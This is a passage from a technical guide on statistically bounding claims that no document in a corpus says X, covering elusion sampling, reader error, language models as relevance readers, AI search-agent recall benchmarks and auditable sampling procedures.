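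It also needs a random sample of relevant documents, correctly labelled. In the running example, drawing 300 of them would mean reading about 25,900 of the 50,000 documents. Starting from the 90 that the search has already found would take much less reading, but the result would apply only to altered versions of documents that the search can find. A searcher who has found no relevant documents can alter only planted ones, and the bound then applies to altered versions of documents like those.

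## Errors by the people and models that read the sample

Planted documents can show whether a search returns what it should, but a reader still has to recognise which documents are relevant. The bounds on missed documents have so far assumed that the reader labels every sampled document correctly. In practice, both people and language models miss some relevant documents and label some irrelevant ones as relevant.

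### When the reader misses relevant documents

Reader sensitivity is the share of relevant documents that the reader recognises. If elusion is p and sensitivity is s, a randomly drawn document is both relevant and recognised with probability s × p. If the reader flags nothing in the sample, the result puts an upper bound on s × p, so the upper bound on p is higher.

In the running example, a clean sample of 300 documents from the pile of 49,000 bounds s × p at 0.99%. If sensitivity is at least 80%, elusion could be as high as 0.99%/0.8, or 1.24%. That is about 609 relevant documents in the pile, compared with 487 for a perfect reader.

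Sensitivity has to be measured, and the measurement has its own sampling error. Suppose a reader recognises 45 of 50 known relevant documents that were mixed into the stack without the reader's knowledge. The estimated sensitivity is 90%. If the two bounds share the 5% risk of error equally, the exact lower bound on sensitivity is about 78%, and the upper bound on s × p rises to 1.22%. Dividing 1.22% by the lower bound on sensitivity gives an elusion of up to 1.56%, or about 766 documents.

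Reading the whole corpus doesn't guarantee finding every relevant document. If one of 50,000 documents says X, a reader with a sensitivity of 80% who reads them all still has a 20% chance of missing it. Adding a second reader helps less if the two tend to miss the same documents, just as with two searches.

Recall estimates are less vulnerable to readers overlooking relevant documents, because a reader who overlooks the same share in the retrieved set and the unretrieved pile lowers both counts by the same proportion. A claim that the search missed few or no relevant documents depends only on the count from the pile, so no matching error in the retrieved set offsets the undercount.

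### When the reader flags irrelevant documents

Specificity is the share of irrelevant documents that the reader correctly rejects. A reader with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of them. In a set of 49,000 irrelevant documents, this reader would flag about 490, the same number a perfect reader would find if elusion were 1%. About 95% of samples of 300 would contain at least one false alarm, so a test that requires a sample with no flagged documents would nearly always fail.

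False alarms also distort the recall estimate, because the unretrieved pile contains far more irrelevant documents than the retrieved set does. Suppose a search found 90 relevant documents and missed ten, for a recall of 90%. A reader who wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant documents adds about nine to the count of relevant documents found and 490 to the count missed. Even if this reader recognises every relevant document, estimated recall is 99/599, or 17%.

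False alarms are quick to check because an expert only has to reread the documents that the reader flagged, three or so in a sample of 300. Checking for misses means rereading the other 297. A team that can't recheck the flagged documents can count them all as relevant and still get a valid upper bound, because false alarms only raise it. The team must also divide the bound by the reader's sensitivity to account for misses.

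### Correcting for both errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. If c is specificity, the share of documents that the reader flags is, on average,

q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

The first part is relevant documents that the reader recognises, and the second is false alarms. Solving for p gives

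p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a reader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags six of 300 documents, or 2%, as relevant. The formula gives a corrected rate of (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.99 − 1), or 1.27%, which is about 620 relevant documents in the pile.

The result is very sensitive to the specificity when relevant documents are rare. The table uses the same six flags and 80% sensitivity throughout.

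| Assumed specificity | Estimated relevant documents in the pile |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0 |
| 98.5% | 312 |
| 99% | 620 |
| 99.5% | 925 |
| 100% | 1,225 |

Measuring a specificity near 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 irrelevant documents with reliable labels, five times the sample size. If the reader had flagged two documents instead of six, the estimate at 99% specificity would have been about −207 documents, which is impossible.

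The formula is also unstable if the reader is not much better than chance. For a reader who flags 30% of relevant documents and 20% of irrelevant ones, s + c − 1 is 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies any sampling error in q by ten.

### How reliable are human readers?

In their 2020 chapter on vetting legal software, Grossman and Cormack collect estimates of the share of relevant documents that human reviewers recognise. The share ranged from 25% to 80% and averaged 59% in their 2011 study, and it averaged 50% in a 2010 study by Roitblat and colleagues. If reviewers who recognise 59% of relevant documents found none in a sample of 300 from the running example's pile, the upper bound on relevant documents in the pile would be about 820. If they recognise only 25%, the bound would be about 1,950.

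Recall and precision depend on whose labels count as correct. Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2021 that if one expert read a whole collection and was scored against a second expert's labels, the first would score about 65% on both. A majority vote of three experts might score about 75%. Some of the disagreement could be over what the criterion means, in which case neither expert has made a mistake.

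In a 2012 law review article, Grossman and Cormack proposed human error as an alternative to the view that relevance is just a matter of opinion. A second look can correct an error, but if two careful people disagree about whether a document says X, a claim that no document says X has to specify whose reading it uses.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an Irish lawsuit over an insurance company's failure, for which experienced barristers reviewed documents. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe the review in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. They say earlier work, including a 2010 paper on assessor error by Webber, Oard and colleagues, showed long ago that reviewers are not infallible. The barristers worked under unusually good conditions, with a testing budget of about €3 million, and were paid full commercial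 rates.

The barristers worked in pairs, had the same briefing, and each read a tenth of their partner's documents. In 12 reviews, agreement on those shared documents ranged from 56% to 97%, and it was below 80% in four. The pair that agreed on only 56% was applying a criterion on which another pair had agreed 89% of the time. In five reviews, solicitors who knew the case well also read the shared documents, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

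Many of these disagreements were large. For three of the criteria, the barristers used a four-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Not Relevant". On one criterion, their ratings were at least two steps apart for 20% of documents. On another, they chose opposite ends of the scale for 113 of 2,399 documents.

Individual barristers also drifted from the criterion as they worked. In one review by four barristers, the software sent each of them documents from about the same stage of the ranking. But in their 35th batches, one marked 3% of the documents relevant and the others marked 25%, 59% and 100%.

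Percentage agreement can be misleadingly high when relevant documents are rare. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 documents from a discard pile and each flags five as relevant, with none in common. They agree on 99% of the documents but disagree about every document that either of them flagged.

### The same sample, read twice

The same lawsuit shows how much an elusion test can depend on who reads the sample. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), which Forrest cites against elusion tests, compared two software tools on documents from the case. For one of the tools, the barristers who had done the review read an elusion sample, and then an independent reader read the same sample.

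One request asked for documents about the administrators' management of the company. Estimated recall was 89% using the original barristers' labels and 15% using the independent reader's. Given these estimates and the number of relevant documents found, the original barristers must have marked about 0.7% of the sample relevant and the independent reader about 31%.

The independent reading is easier to believe in this case. The original barristers' labels imply that the whole collection held about 9,000 relevant documents. But when the barristers reviewed documents for this request with the other tool, they marked about 23,500 relevant, even though that review stopped early.

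Harbison and colleagues explain that people reading an elusion sample have an incentive to mark as few documents relevant as possible, because this raises the recall they can report. But independent labels don't guarantee a better estimate. On one request, the original barristers' labels gave a recall of 67% and independent labels gave 93%, while a broader blind test gave 42%.

### Blind validation

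That broader test, which O'Halloran and colleagues call a confusion test, extends the Broiler Chicken protocol to two tools. They grouped the documents by which tool had sent them for review and how the barristers had labelled them. An independent person then read 400 documents from each of ten groups and 1,600 that neither tool had sent for review, without knowing any document's group or earlier labels.

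The test therefore applies one person's standard to every group. Besides the five overestimates that Forrest quotes, a sixth request had results from both tests. For that request, the elusion test gave a recall of 40%, lower than the confusion test's 54%.

The size of the overestimates is somewhat uncertain, because the two papers on this lawsuit give different confusion-test results. For one request, O'Halloran and colleagues report a recall of 69% and Harbison and colleagues report 88%. The elusion test gave 89%, which was too high by either 20 points or one point. The largest gap between the two tests is similar in both papers, at 36 and 32 points.

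Even an independent, blind reader can make mistakes, although O'Halloran and colleagues say that such a reader removes "all bias and subjectivity" from the test. With only one reader, nobody can tell how often those mistakes happen.

*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two validation designs that deal with reading errors by comparing the recall of the software-assisted review with the recall that people would have achieved by reading everything. Both designs build blind reading into the review itself. They aim to avoid a circular test, in which the same decisions train the software, determine when to stop, and measure the result.

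Suppose an independent person reads a random sample of the corpus and marks 100 documents relevant. The software-assisted review had found and accepted 62 of them, so its recall is 62%. Suppose ordinary reviewers also read the whole sample, mixed in with their other work so that they couldn't recognise it as a test, and accepted 65 of the 100. Reading the entire corpus by hand would then have achieved a recall of about 65%, so using the software accounts for only about three points of the 38-point shortfall.

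Cormack and colleagues conclude that a recall estimate is valid only if it comes from independent labels, and useful only for comparing methods. Grossman and Cormack had made the same argument in 2021 with a medical analogy. A five-year survival rate helps a doctor choose between treatments, but it can't show whether a particular patient has been cured.

Search-engine research supports using recall to compare search systems. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes a 1998 experiment by Ellen Voorhees. People disagreed about which documents were relevant, but their labels ranked the systems in much the same order. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated the experiment on a newer collection, with two additional people labelling each topic, and again found low agreement but stable rankings.

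A ranking of search systems can be correct even if every count behind it is wrong. If a reader misses 40% of the relevant documents that each system finds, every count is 40% too low but the order stays the same. The ranking can therefore help a searcher choose a method, but someone claiming that X appears in no document still needs a bound on the number of relevant documents missed, and that bound depends on how accurately the reader judges the sample.

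### Language models as readers

A language model can read an entire discard pile for much less than people would charge. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) compared rankings of 77 sets of search results at TREC and found that those based on a model's labels closely matched those based on human labels. This agreement doesn't show how many relevant documents the model missed.

Systematic reviewers have measured sensitivity and specificity more directly, by having models screen the titles and abstracts of research papers. In the table, the fine-tuned model's results come from *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which summarises published tests. The last column, added here, applies each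 specificity to 49,000 documents, none of them relevant.

| Model or test | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first review | 90.0% | 70.9% | 14,259 |
| GPT-4, first review | 80.6% | 99.6% | 196 |
| GPT-3.5, second review | 95.8% | 11.6% | 43,316 |
| GPT-4, second review | 87.5% | 85.5% | 7,105 |
| Open models, best of 515 prompts | 72.2% | 66.1% | 16,611 |
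| Small fine-tuned model | 91.2% | 86.4% | 6,674 |
| Strongest results listed | 100% | 85.6% to 93% | 3,430 to 7,056 |

Results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models, show how much the task matters. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 0.4% of irrelevant papers in one review and 14.5% in the other. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) also found that a single model's performance depends heavily on the review and the prompt, and that the models' confidence scores were only a limited guide to how often they were right. A team therefore can't use a sensitivity figure from someone else's review to correct its own bound.

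Sensitivity figures are often based on few relevant documents. Yamoah and colleagues ran their model on 8,277 studies, but their reported percentages imply that only about 34 were relevant and the model recognised 31 of them. The exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 76% to 98%. The model also gave identical answers every time they ran it, so its results are repeatable, but running it again would not recover the relevant studies it missed.

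The 2026 Redgrave study, mentioned earlier for its failed elusion test, compares a generative tool with people more directly. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 reviewers using the older software found 64%. The generative review took one lawyer 18 hours, and the team took 1,123 hours. The task required legal judgement because, as Redgrave LLP explains, a document wasn't relevant just because it mentioned opioids or drug promotion.

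Both recall figures rely on one expert, who read 1,000 random documents blind and marked 73 relevant. Redgrave then showed him the model's reasoning for documents that the model had flagged but he had rejected. He changed ten to relevant and called six more borderline. If his new answers are right, he had originally missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

Cameron points out that the expert may have been persuaded instead of corrected. Nobody showed him arguments against the documents he had accepted, and no second expert checked the changes. A fairer test would include arguments in both directions and have another expert judge the disputed documents without knowing which side the model took.

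### When the same model searches and reads

If the AI system that wrote a search also reads the elusion sample, the test can be much weaker than the system's overall sensitivity suggests, because the test depends on the system's sensitivity for the relevant documents the search missed.

Suppose the corpus holds 100 relevant documents, and the model would recognise 80 of them on reading. It would miss the other 20 because they use an expression that it doesn't connect with X. Its search returns 75 of the 80 and none of the 20. That leaves 25 relevant documents in the pile, and the model would recognise only five of them. Its sensitivity is 80% in the whole corpus but 20% in the pile.

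A team that corrected for 80% sensitivity would calculate from 300 clean documents that the search missed at most about 609 relevant documents. The correct upper bound for 20% sensitivity is about 2,430. A clean sample read by this model mostly shows that the pile contains few documents of the kinds the model could already detect.

Using a different model to read the sample should help, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A person who hasn't seen the search terms is a better choice. The most useful documents for measuring a reader's sensitivity in the pile of unreturned documents are relevant ones that the search missed, including any planted ones.

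### Combining model labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap model labels with a few reliable human ones. It uses the human labels to estimate how far the model's count is off, then corrects the count. For a discard pile, it works like this:

1. Have the model label every document in the pile, and calculate the share that it flags.
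2. Draw a random sample of the pile and have people label it without seeing the model's labels.
3. For each sampled document, subtract the model's label from the human one, counting relevant as 1 and irrelevant as 0. The result is 1 if the model missed a relevant document, −1 if it raised a false alarm, and 0 if the labels agree.
4. Average these differences and add the average to the share from step 1.
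5. Calculate the interval from how much the differences vary. If v is their variance and n is the number of human labels, the standard error is √(v/n).

The correction works on average however bad the model is, because the random sample measures the model's errors in this pile. But it assumes that the human labels are right.

Suppose the model flags 1,470 of the 49,000 documents, or 3%. People label a random 1,000, of which the model flagged 30. They find that 20 of the 30 were false alarms and that the model also missed five relevant documents. The average difference between the people's labels and the model's is (5 − 20)/1,000, or −1.5%, so estimated elusion is 3% − 1.5% = 1.5%, or 735 documents.

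In this case, the model's labels make the estimate less precise. The people found 15 relevant documents in their sample of 1,000, so their labels alone also give 1.5%, with a 95% margin of about 0.75 percentage points. The prediction-powered estimate has a margin of about 0.98 points, and it would need about 1,680 human labels to match the precision that 1,000 human labels give alone.

The simple version saves human labels only if the share of documents on which the model and the people disagree is smaller than the share that are relevant. When relevant documents are rare, this roughly means that more than half of the documents the model flags must be relevant, and here only a third were. A refined version gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. With the best weight for this example, about a third, it needs roughly a fifth fewer human labels than a sample without the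 model.

Using a model reduces the number of human labels needed by much more when relevant documents are common and the model is accurate. If 20% of documents are relevant, and the model recognises 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about 160 human labels combined with the model's labels give an estimate as precise as 1,000 human labels alone. This could help in estimating how many relevant documents a large retrieved set contains.

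Combining a model's labels with people's helps much less when misses in the discard pile are very rare. The model's labels can't show which relevant documents it failed to recognise, so people still have to look for those in a random sample of the documents it rejected. If they find none and the model's labels match theirs on every sampled document, the usual interval has zero width, as the textbook interval does for a clean sample. The team needs an exact bound instead, which again depends on the number of documents people have read.

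For example, suppose the model flags 490 documents in the pile, and people read them all and find none relevant. They then read a random 300 of the remaining 48,510 and find none relevant there either. The exact binomial bound is 482 missed documents, five fewer than the 487 they would have got by reading only a random 300 from the whole pile and finding none relevant.

The gain is so small because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower limit on how much an auditor must read also applies when a model chooses the documents. The model may still be worth running on the whole pile, since it might find a document that says X, and one confirmed find would disprove the claim that no such document exists. If only a few such documents existed, a random sample of 300 would be very unlikely to include one.

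## How an AI's claim that "no source says X" can carry a stated bound

When an AI research tool reports that no source says X, it has usually run some searches, read some of the results and found nothing. The reliability of that report depends first on how often the same kind of search finds a source that exists. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure this rate, called recall, and in most of them it is below one half.

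### How much AI searches find

A patent invalidity search looks for earlier documents that would undermine a patent. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the best result, finding an average of 55% of the references on the answer list. It ran in Hermes, a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). In two other harnesses, the same model found 28.7% and 7.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol did worse in Hermes, finding 10.3% there and 31.8% in the Claude Code harness. Failed runs count as zero, which may explain some of the low scores, but a recall figure still applies to a model and harness together.

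For an absence claim, the more important figure is how often a search finds nothing at all. Even the best combination found none of the listed references in 32.5% of cases, and a claim that nothing relevant existed would have been false in all of them.

Searches of the scientific literature have a similar problem. *Inspire* (2026) asks models for earlier papers that bear on an open research problem. Claude Opus 5 again did best, but its top ten suggestions included only 21.5% of the labelled papers on average, and none in 27.7% of cases. In 17.4% of cases the model never came across a relevant paper, so in roughly another 10% it came across at least one but left it out of its top ten. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) also separates papers that never appeared in the results from those that appeared but that the model didn't open.

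In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave research agents the topics of 72 published surveys and counted how many of the surveys' 3,815 cited papers the agents found. The best of seven commercial agents, tested in late 2025, found 20.9%. Three newer models found between 20.9% and 25.1%. The one with the highest recall listed an average of 171 papers per survey, and the surveys cited only 8% of them.

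These percentages measure agreement with somebody's list, which may differ from recall of all relevant papers. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) notes that people also cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as crediting software. A search can miss those papers without missing any evidence. Surveys also leave out relevant papers, and finding them doesn't raise a search's score.

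Part of the shortfall comes from the search tools. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested several on a fixed corpus, using each full question as the query. The best embedding model's top five results contained 14.5% of the documents needed as evidence, its top 100 contained 47.7%, and its top 1,000 contained 76.7%. The top 1,000 results from BM25, a standard keyword method, contained only 13.7%. An agent can write better queries than the raw question, but one that reads five results per query can easily miss most of the evidence.

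Looking at many documents doesn't guarantee finding a relevant one either. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), none of three agents found a correct paper for 20 of 1,111 queries, though they went through an average of about 890, 610 and 410 candidate papers on those queries. If all three had reported that no paper fit, their agreement would have sounded convincing, but they would have been wrong.

Few benchmarks test absence claims directly. *AutoResearchBench* (2026) has 600 questions that each describe a paper through obscure details. For 60 of them, annotators changed a detail so that no paper in the corpus should fit, making "none" the right answer. Always answering "none" would be correct on 10% of the questions, slightly more than the best model's 9.4%. The corpus holds more than three million papers, too many for the annotators to read, so they accepted a question as unanswerable if people and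 models had searched for a match and found none. The benchmark's own absence claims therefore rest on searches too.

Models also seem to be poor at noticing missing evidence. *EchoSpec* (2026) deleted the main evidence for some questions and found that the tested models declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often than when the evidence was there. Training can make this worse. A small Qwen model declined 47% of such questions before training with Search-R1, a method for training search agents, and between 3% and 14% afterward.

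*A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its assistant correctly declined all 12 questions that the corpus couldn't answer. But with only 12 questions, this result only shows that the rate of correct refusals is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

### Partial lists mistaken for complete ones

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify when finding nothing justifies the answer "no". In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the model is given the official index of all titles and the phrase isn't there, it should answer no. If it is given only the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track when the question is about all tracks, it should answer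 that it doesn't know.

In one study, the rule was that absence from a source justifies a "no" only if the source is complete and covers everything the question asks about. The researchers built 2,500 pairs of examples, with each pair sharing the same question and listed facts and differing only in coverage. Without special instructions, the three models tested wrongly answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have said they didn't know.

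The errors depended heavily on how the example described its coverage. When researchers gave the models the rule, asked them to reason step by step and stated outright whether the list was complete or partial, the models got both members of a pair right 95% to 100% of the time. With the same instructions, but with only the type of source to indicate whether the list was complete, they got both right 6% to 15% of the time. The models were all small (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5), and larger ones may do better. Still, a search tool could easily print "these are the top 20 matches, and 49,980 documents remain unexamined" above its results.

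### An audit that others can check

A better-supported absence claim needs a sample from the unread documents and a record that lets other people check how the sample arose. In the running example, a search of 50,000 documents returned 1,000, and none of them says X. Suppose that X is "the supplier gave a discount that the signed contract doesn't mention". An audit could go like this:

1. Define X closely enough that two people would label the same documents. The definition has to settle whether an offer of a discount counts, whether a hint counts, and whether a letter denying the discount counts. Two people should try it first on documents written to be borderline. On ordinary documents they would agree nearly every time, because almost none of those are relevant.
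2. Freeze the corpus and list it. Each document gets an identifier and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Whoever keeps the files should make the list, since a searcher who makes it could leave documents out. It should also name what it excludes, such as attachments with no readable text.
3. Record the search: the queries, dates, software versions and cutoff, and which documents somebody actually opened.
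4. Have someone other than the searcher draw the sample, using a published random seed.
5. Have people who don't know where the documents came from read the sample, with test documents mixed in to measure how many relevant ones they recognise.
6. Publish the label of every sampled document, the calculation and the bound. If the documents are confidential, a neutral person can hold the labels.

The search record has to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business AI agents may do, gives each piece of required evidence one of four statuses: found, no match, failed lookup or out of date. A database timeout doesn't show that anything is absent. Even "no match" counts as a confirmed negative only if the source covers enough of the relevant material.

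A record that looks honest may also be incomplete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party isn't enough to establish that nothing is missing. The sampler can reduce this problem by building the discard pile from the full list of the corpus and removing only the documents recorded as read. If the searcher forgot to record something, the pile only gets bigger. Documents that appeared in the results but that nobody opened belong in the pile too. A searcher could still hide a document by recording it as read and irrelevant, so it is worth also drawing a few documents from the retrieved set.

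The seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. With the same seed, program and list, anyone can reproduce the sample. But a searcher who chooses the seed can rig the sample. If they already know about 490 relevant documents in the pile, about one seed in 20 gives a sample of 300 that avoids them all, and a computer can find such a seed in seconds. If the seed is public before the list is final, the searcher can rearrange the list instead. So the searcher should fix the list, program and sample size first, then use a seed they can't control or predict, such as the numbers from a later lottery draw.

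If the sample contains a document that says X, the absence claim is false and the audit has done its job. If it doesn't, the searcher could publish a statement like this:

> Before our search began, the records office listed 50,000 documents dated up to 30 June. Our search returned 1,000 of them. We read all 1,000 and found none that says X. An outside auditor drew 300 of the other 49,000 at random, and two readers who knew nothing of the search found none that says X. Between them, they recognised all 59 test documents that the auditor had mixed in. At 95% confidence, at most 637 of those 49,000 documents say X, if the readers recognise real documents of this kind as reliably as the test documents.

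The figure is 637, rather than the 485 for perfect readers, because it allows for documents that the readers might overlook. The calculation is the same as in the previous section, with the 5% error split equally between the two bounds. The bound from the 300 clean documents is 1.22%, and the lowest sensitivity consistent with finding all 59 test documents is 93.9%. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.30% of the pile.

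The statement doesn't cover documents missing from the list, later documents, or relevant ones that somebody overlooked among the 1,000 retrieved. It also doesn't show whether the supplier gave the discount, since that could have happened without anyone writing it down.

### What a clean sample says about one document

Most readers of that statement will want to know whether any document says X. The sample is almost no help with that, because ruling out even one such document at 95% confidence means reading 95% of the pile. Recall can't help either, because it is undefined if no document says X.

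By Bayes' rule, a clean sample barely lowers the probability that a document says X if at most one document does. Suppose that before the audit there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the 49,000 documents in the pile says X, and otherwise none does. A random sample of 300 would miss that document 99.4% of the time. This is M, the chance of finding nothing if the document exists, in the formula from the patent search example in the section on stopping rules. The formula gives a new probability of 49.8%.

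The sample is much more useful if X would appear either in many documents or in none. In the table, the starting point stays at 50%, and the number of documents that say X, if any do, varies.

| Documents that say X, if any do | Chance that a sample of 300 misses them all | Probability that they exist, after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 48.5% |
| 100 | 54.1% | 35.1% |
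| 490 | 4.9% | 4.6% |

So the same clean sample can be good evidence that a company didn't widely give secret discounts, but nearly useless for ruling out a single letter about one discount.

For a single document, the original search may be better evidence than the sample. Claude Opus 5 found 55% of the references in its best patent setup. If it had the same chance of finding a single document here, finding nothing would reduce the probability that it exists from 50% to 31%. A random sample would have to cover 55% of the pile, about 26,950 documents, to reduce it as much. But the 55% comes from a different task with different documents, whereas the sample's 99.4% follows from how the auditor drew it.

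The 50% is an opinion, and people will disagree about it. An audit report can avoid that argument by publishing M and letting readers supply their own starting probability.

### Having a model read everything

A language model can read all 49,000 documents in the pile, one at a time, and flag any that seem to say X. A person then checks those. This replaces a small random sample with a complete but imperfect reading, and the result depends on the model's sensitivity.

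If sensitivity is 95%, M is 0.05, and the same 50% starting probability falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, when the model finds nothing. The table gives the results for other sensitivities and for a lower starting probability.

| Sensitivity | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

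Measuring the sensitivity requires a separate test, most likely with planted documents, because the corpus has no known relevant documents to test with. Finding all of 59 planted documents supports a sensitivity of at least 95%.

Fewer test documents are enough for a weaker kind of guarantee. Suppose the auditor plants 19 documents and certifies that the corpus has no real document saying X only if the model finds all 19 and nothing else relevant. If one real document does say X and resembles the planted ones, the auditor certifies wrongly only when the model finds all 19 planted documents and misses the real one. Each of the 20 documents is equally likely to be the only one missed, so this happens in at most 1 in 20 such audits. A model with poor sensitivity will usually miss a planted document too, in which case the auditor certifies nothing.

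This takes far less reading than 46,550 documents, but only because it assumes that the real document resembles the planted ones. If the only letter about the discount calls it "the usual arrangement", and the model doesn't connect that phrase with X, its sensitivity for that letter might be 20%. The probability would then fall only from 50% to 44%, whatever the results for the planted documents. The minimum of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari requires much more reading to rule out one document, but it holds without that assumption.

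The person who checks the flagged documents can also reject relevant ones by mistake. If the model recognises 95% of relevant documents and the checker accepts 95% of those, the combined sensitivity is about 90%, and a 50% prior probability that a source says X falls only to about 9% when none is found. The planted documents should therefore go through both steps.

Most of the human work is checking false alarms. Checking the 490 false alarms from a model with 99% specificity would take about 20 to 25 hours at the reading speeds that Oard and Webber report. With GPT-4's specificity in the second review in the previous section's table, checking the false alarms would take 280 to 360 hours.

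It is still worth having people read a random 300 of the documents the model rejected. If the model wrongly rejected 490 relevant documents because it misinterpreted an expression in them, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The random sample catches common mistakes of any kind, and the planted documents test for rare mistakes of the kinds that somebody thought of.

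### Many claims at once

A long AI-written report may contain dozens of absence claims. If each of 50 claims has its own 95% bound, an average of up to 2.5 bounds will be too low. To be 95% confident in all 50, the auditor divides the 5% chance of error among them, as with repeated elusion tests, so each claim gets 0.1%. The bound for a clean sample then rises from 3/n to 6.9/n, because −ln(0.001) is about 6.9.

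The table assumes that one search serves all the claims and leaves the same pile of 49,000 documents, and that the readers make no mistakes.

| Claims | Upper bound for each after 300 clean documents | Clean documents needed to bound each at 1%, whatever the size of the pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | 299 |
| 10 | 855 | 528 |
| 50 | 1,111 | 688 |
| 1,000 | 1,586 | 986 |

Fifty claims need a sample only a little more than twice as large as one claim does, because readers can check each sampled document against all 50 definitions. This takes longer per document, and readers who have to keep 50 definitions in mind will probably overlook more, so the test documents should cover every claim. The calculation remains valid even if the claims are related and their bounds tend to fail together.

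If each claim has its own search, each has its own discard pile. The simplest solution is to sample the whole corpus rather than each pile. This also covers any documents that readers of the retrieved sets overlooked.

The claims have to be final before anyone reads the sample. If an AI system drafts 500 absence claims and the report keeps only the 50 with clean samples, the 5% has to cover all 500. A claim added later can use the same sample if its writer knows nothing about the sampled documents or their labels and the audit plan reserved part of the 5% for it. Otherwise, the claim needs a new sample.

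A company might instead want to audit an AI system that answers thousands of questions from the same corpus. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest treating each question-passage pair as one item. The auditor samples pairs where the search didn't return the passage, and checks whether the passage was needed to answer the question.

This bounds the missed evidence across the whole service, but doesn't show that any one answer is right. With 50 questions and 49,000 unreturned passages for each, there are 2.45 million question-passage pairs. If a sample of 300 pairs contains no relevant passages, the bound still allows about 24,300 misses, all of which could belong to one question. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that a separate bound for each question may be more useful, because relevant pairs may be rare in a large corpus.

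### When nobody can list the corpus

All of the sampling methods need a list of documents to draw from, and the open web doesn't have one. An AI system that searches the web sees only what a search engine returns, from an index it can't inspect. Drawing random pages from the results doesn't help, because the search already found those pages.

*SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, avoids the problem by using a fixed collection of 50,000 recent papers for each subject. It notes that tests on the whole web depend on commercial search services. An absence claim can often be limited to a fixed collection too. For example, "No press release on the regulator's website between 2020 and 2025 mentions the recall" covers a set of documents that somebody can download and count. If there are 400, one person can read them all in 16 to 20 hours, and sampling is unnecessary.

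A saved copy of a large part of the web would provide a list to sample from, but the bound would be useless. If none of 300 pages sampled from a billion said X, up to about ten million pages could still say it.

The auditor can get a rough estimate of the AI system's sensitivity by collecting existing pages that make comparable statements, following links and references instead of searching, and checking how many of them the system finds. This estimate has all the weaknesses of any benchmark list. Planting test pages on the public web is a worse test, because a search engine could take a while to index them, and other people might find and believe them in the meantime.

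Many web pages also repeat each other. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, adding copies of a claim filled the top results and made agents stop early. Agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs with one such page, but in 20% to 31% with eight. A web search may be especially likely to miss a source that contradicts a popular story, so "no source disputes this" deserves more suspicion than most absence claims.

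### Matching the claim to the stakes

Fletcher and Stevenson's rule is to keep reading only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. It also applies to deciding how much to check a claim that no source says X. Suppose a wrong claim would cost $100,000, there is a 50% chance that one document says X, and finding it in time would avoid the whole loss.

A random sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of finding a document that says X, allowing for the possibility that none exists, so it is worth about $300. Reading the sample takes 12 to 15 hours, which would cost $4,800 to $12,000 at the legal rates Bagdouri and colleagues quote. A model with 95% sensitivity that reads the whole pile has a 47.5% chance of finding a document, which is worth about $47,500. Checking its 490 false alarms would cost roughly $8,000 to $20,000, plus the cost of running and testing the model. In this example, only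 the full reading is worth paying for.

If a wrong claim would cost only $1,000, neither is worth it, and the searcher should make a weaker claim. The table gives a sentence that each amount of work can support.

| Work done | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A search, with no audit | "We found none in these databases, using these queries, on this date." |
| A search and 300 clean random documents | "At 95% confidence, at most 485 of the 49,000 unread documents say X." |
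| A model read every document and found all 59 planted ones | "A model that finds at least 95% of documents like our test documents read the whole corpus, and we found none." |
| Careful people read every document | "We read every document on this list and found none that says X." |

The second sentence assumes that the readers make no mistakes, and the third needs "at 95% confidence" for the 95% sensitivity. Even the last sentence does not claim that "no document says X", because people also overlook things.

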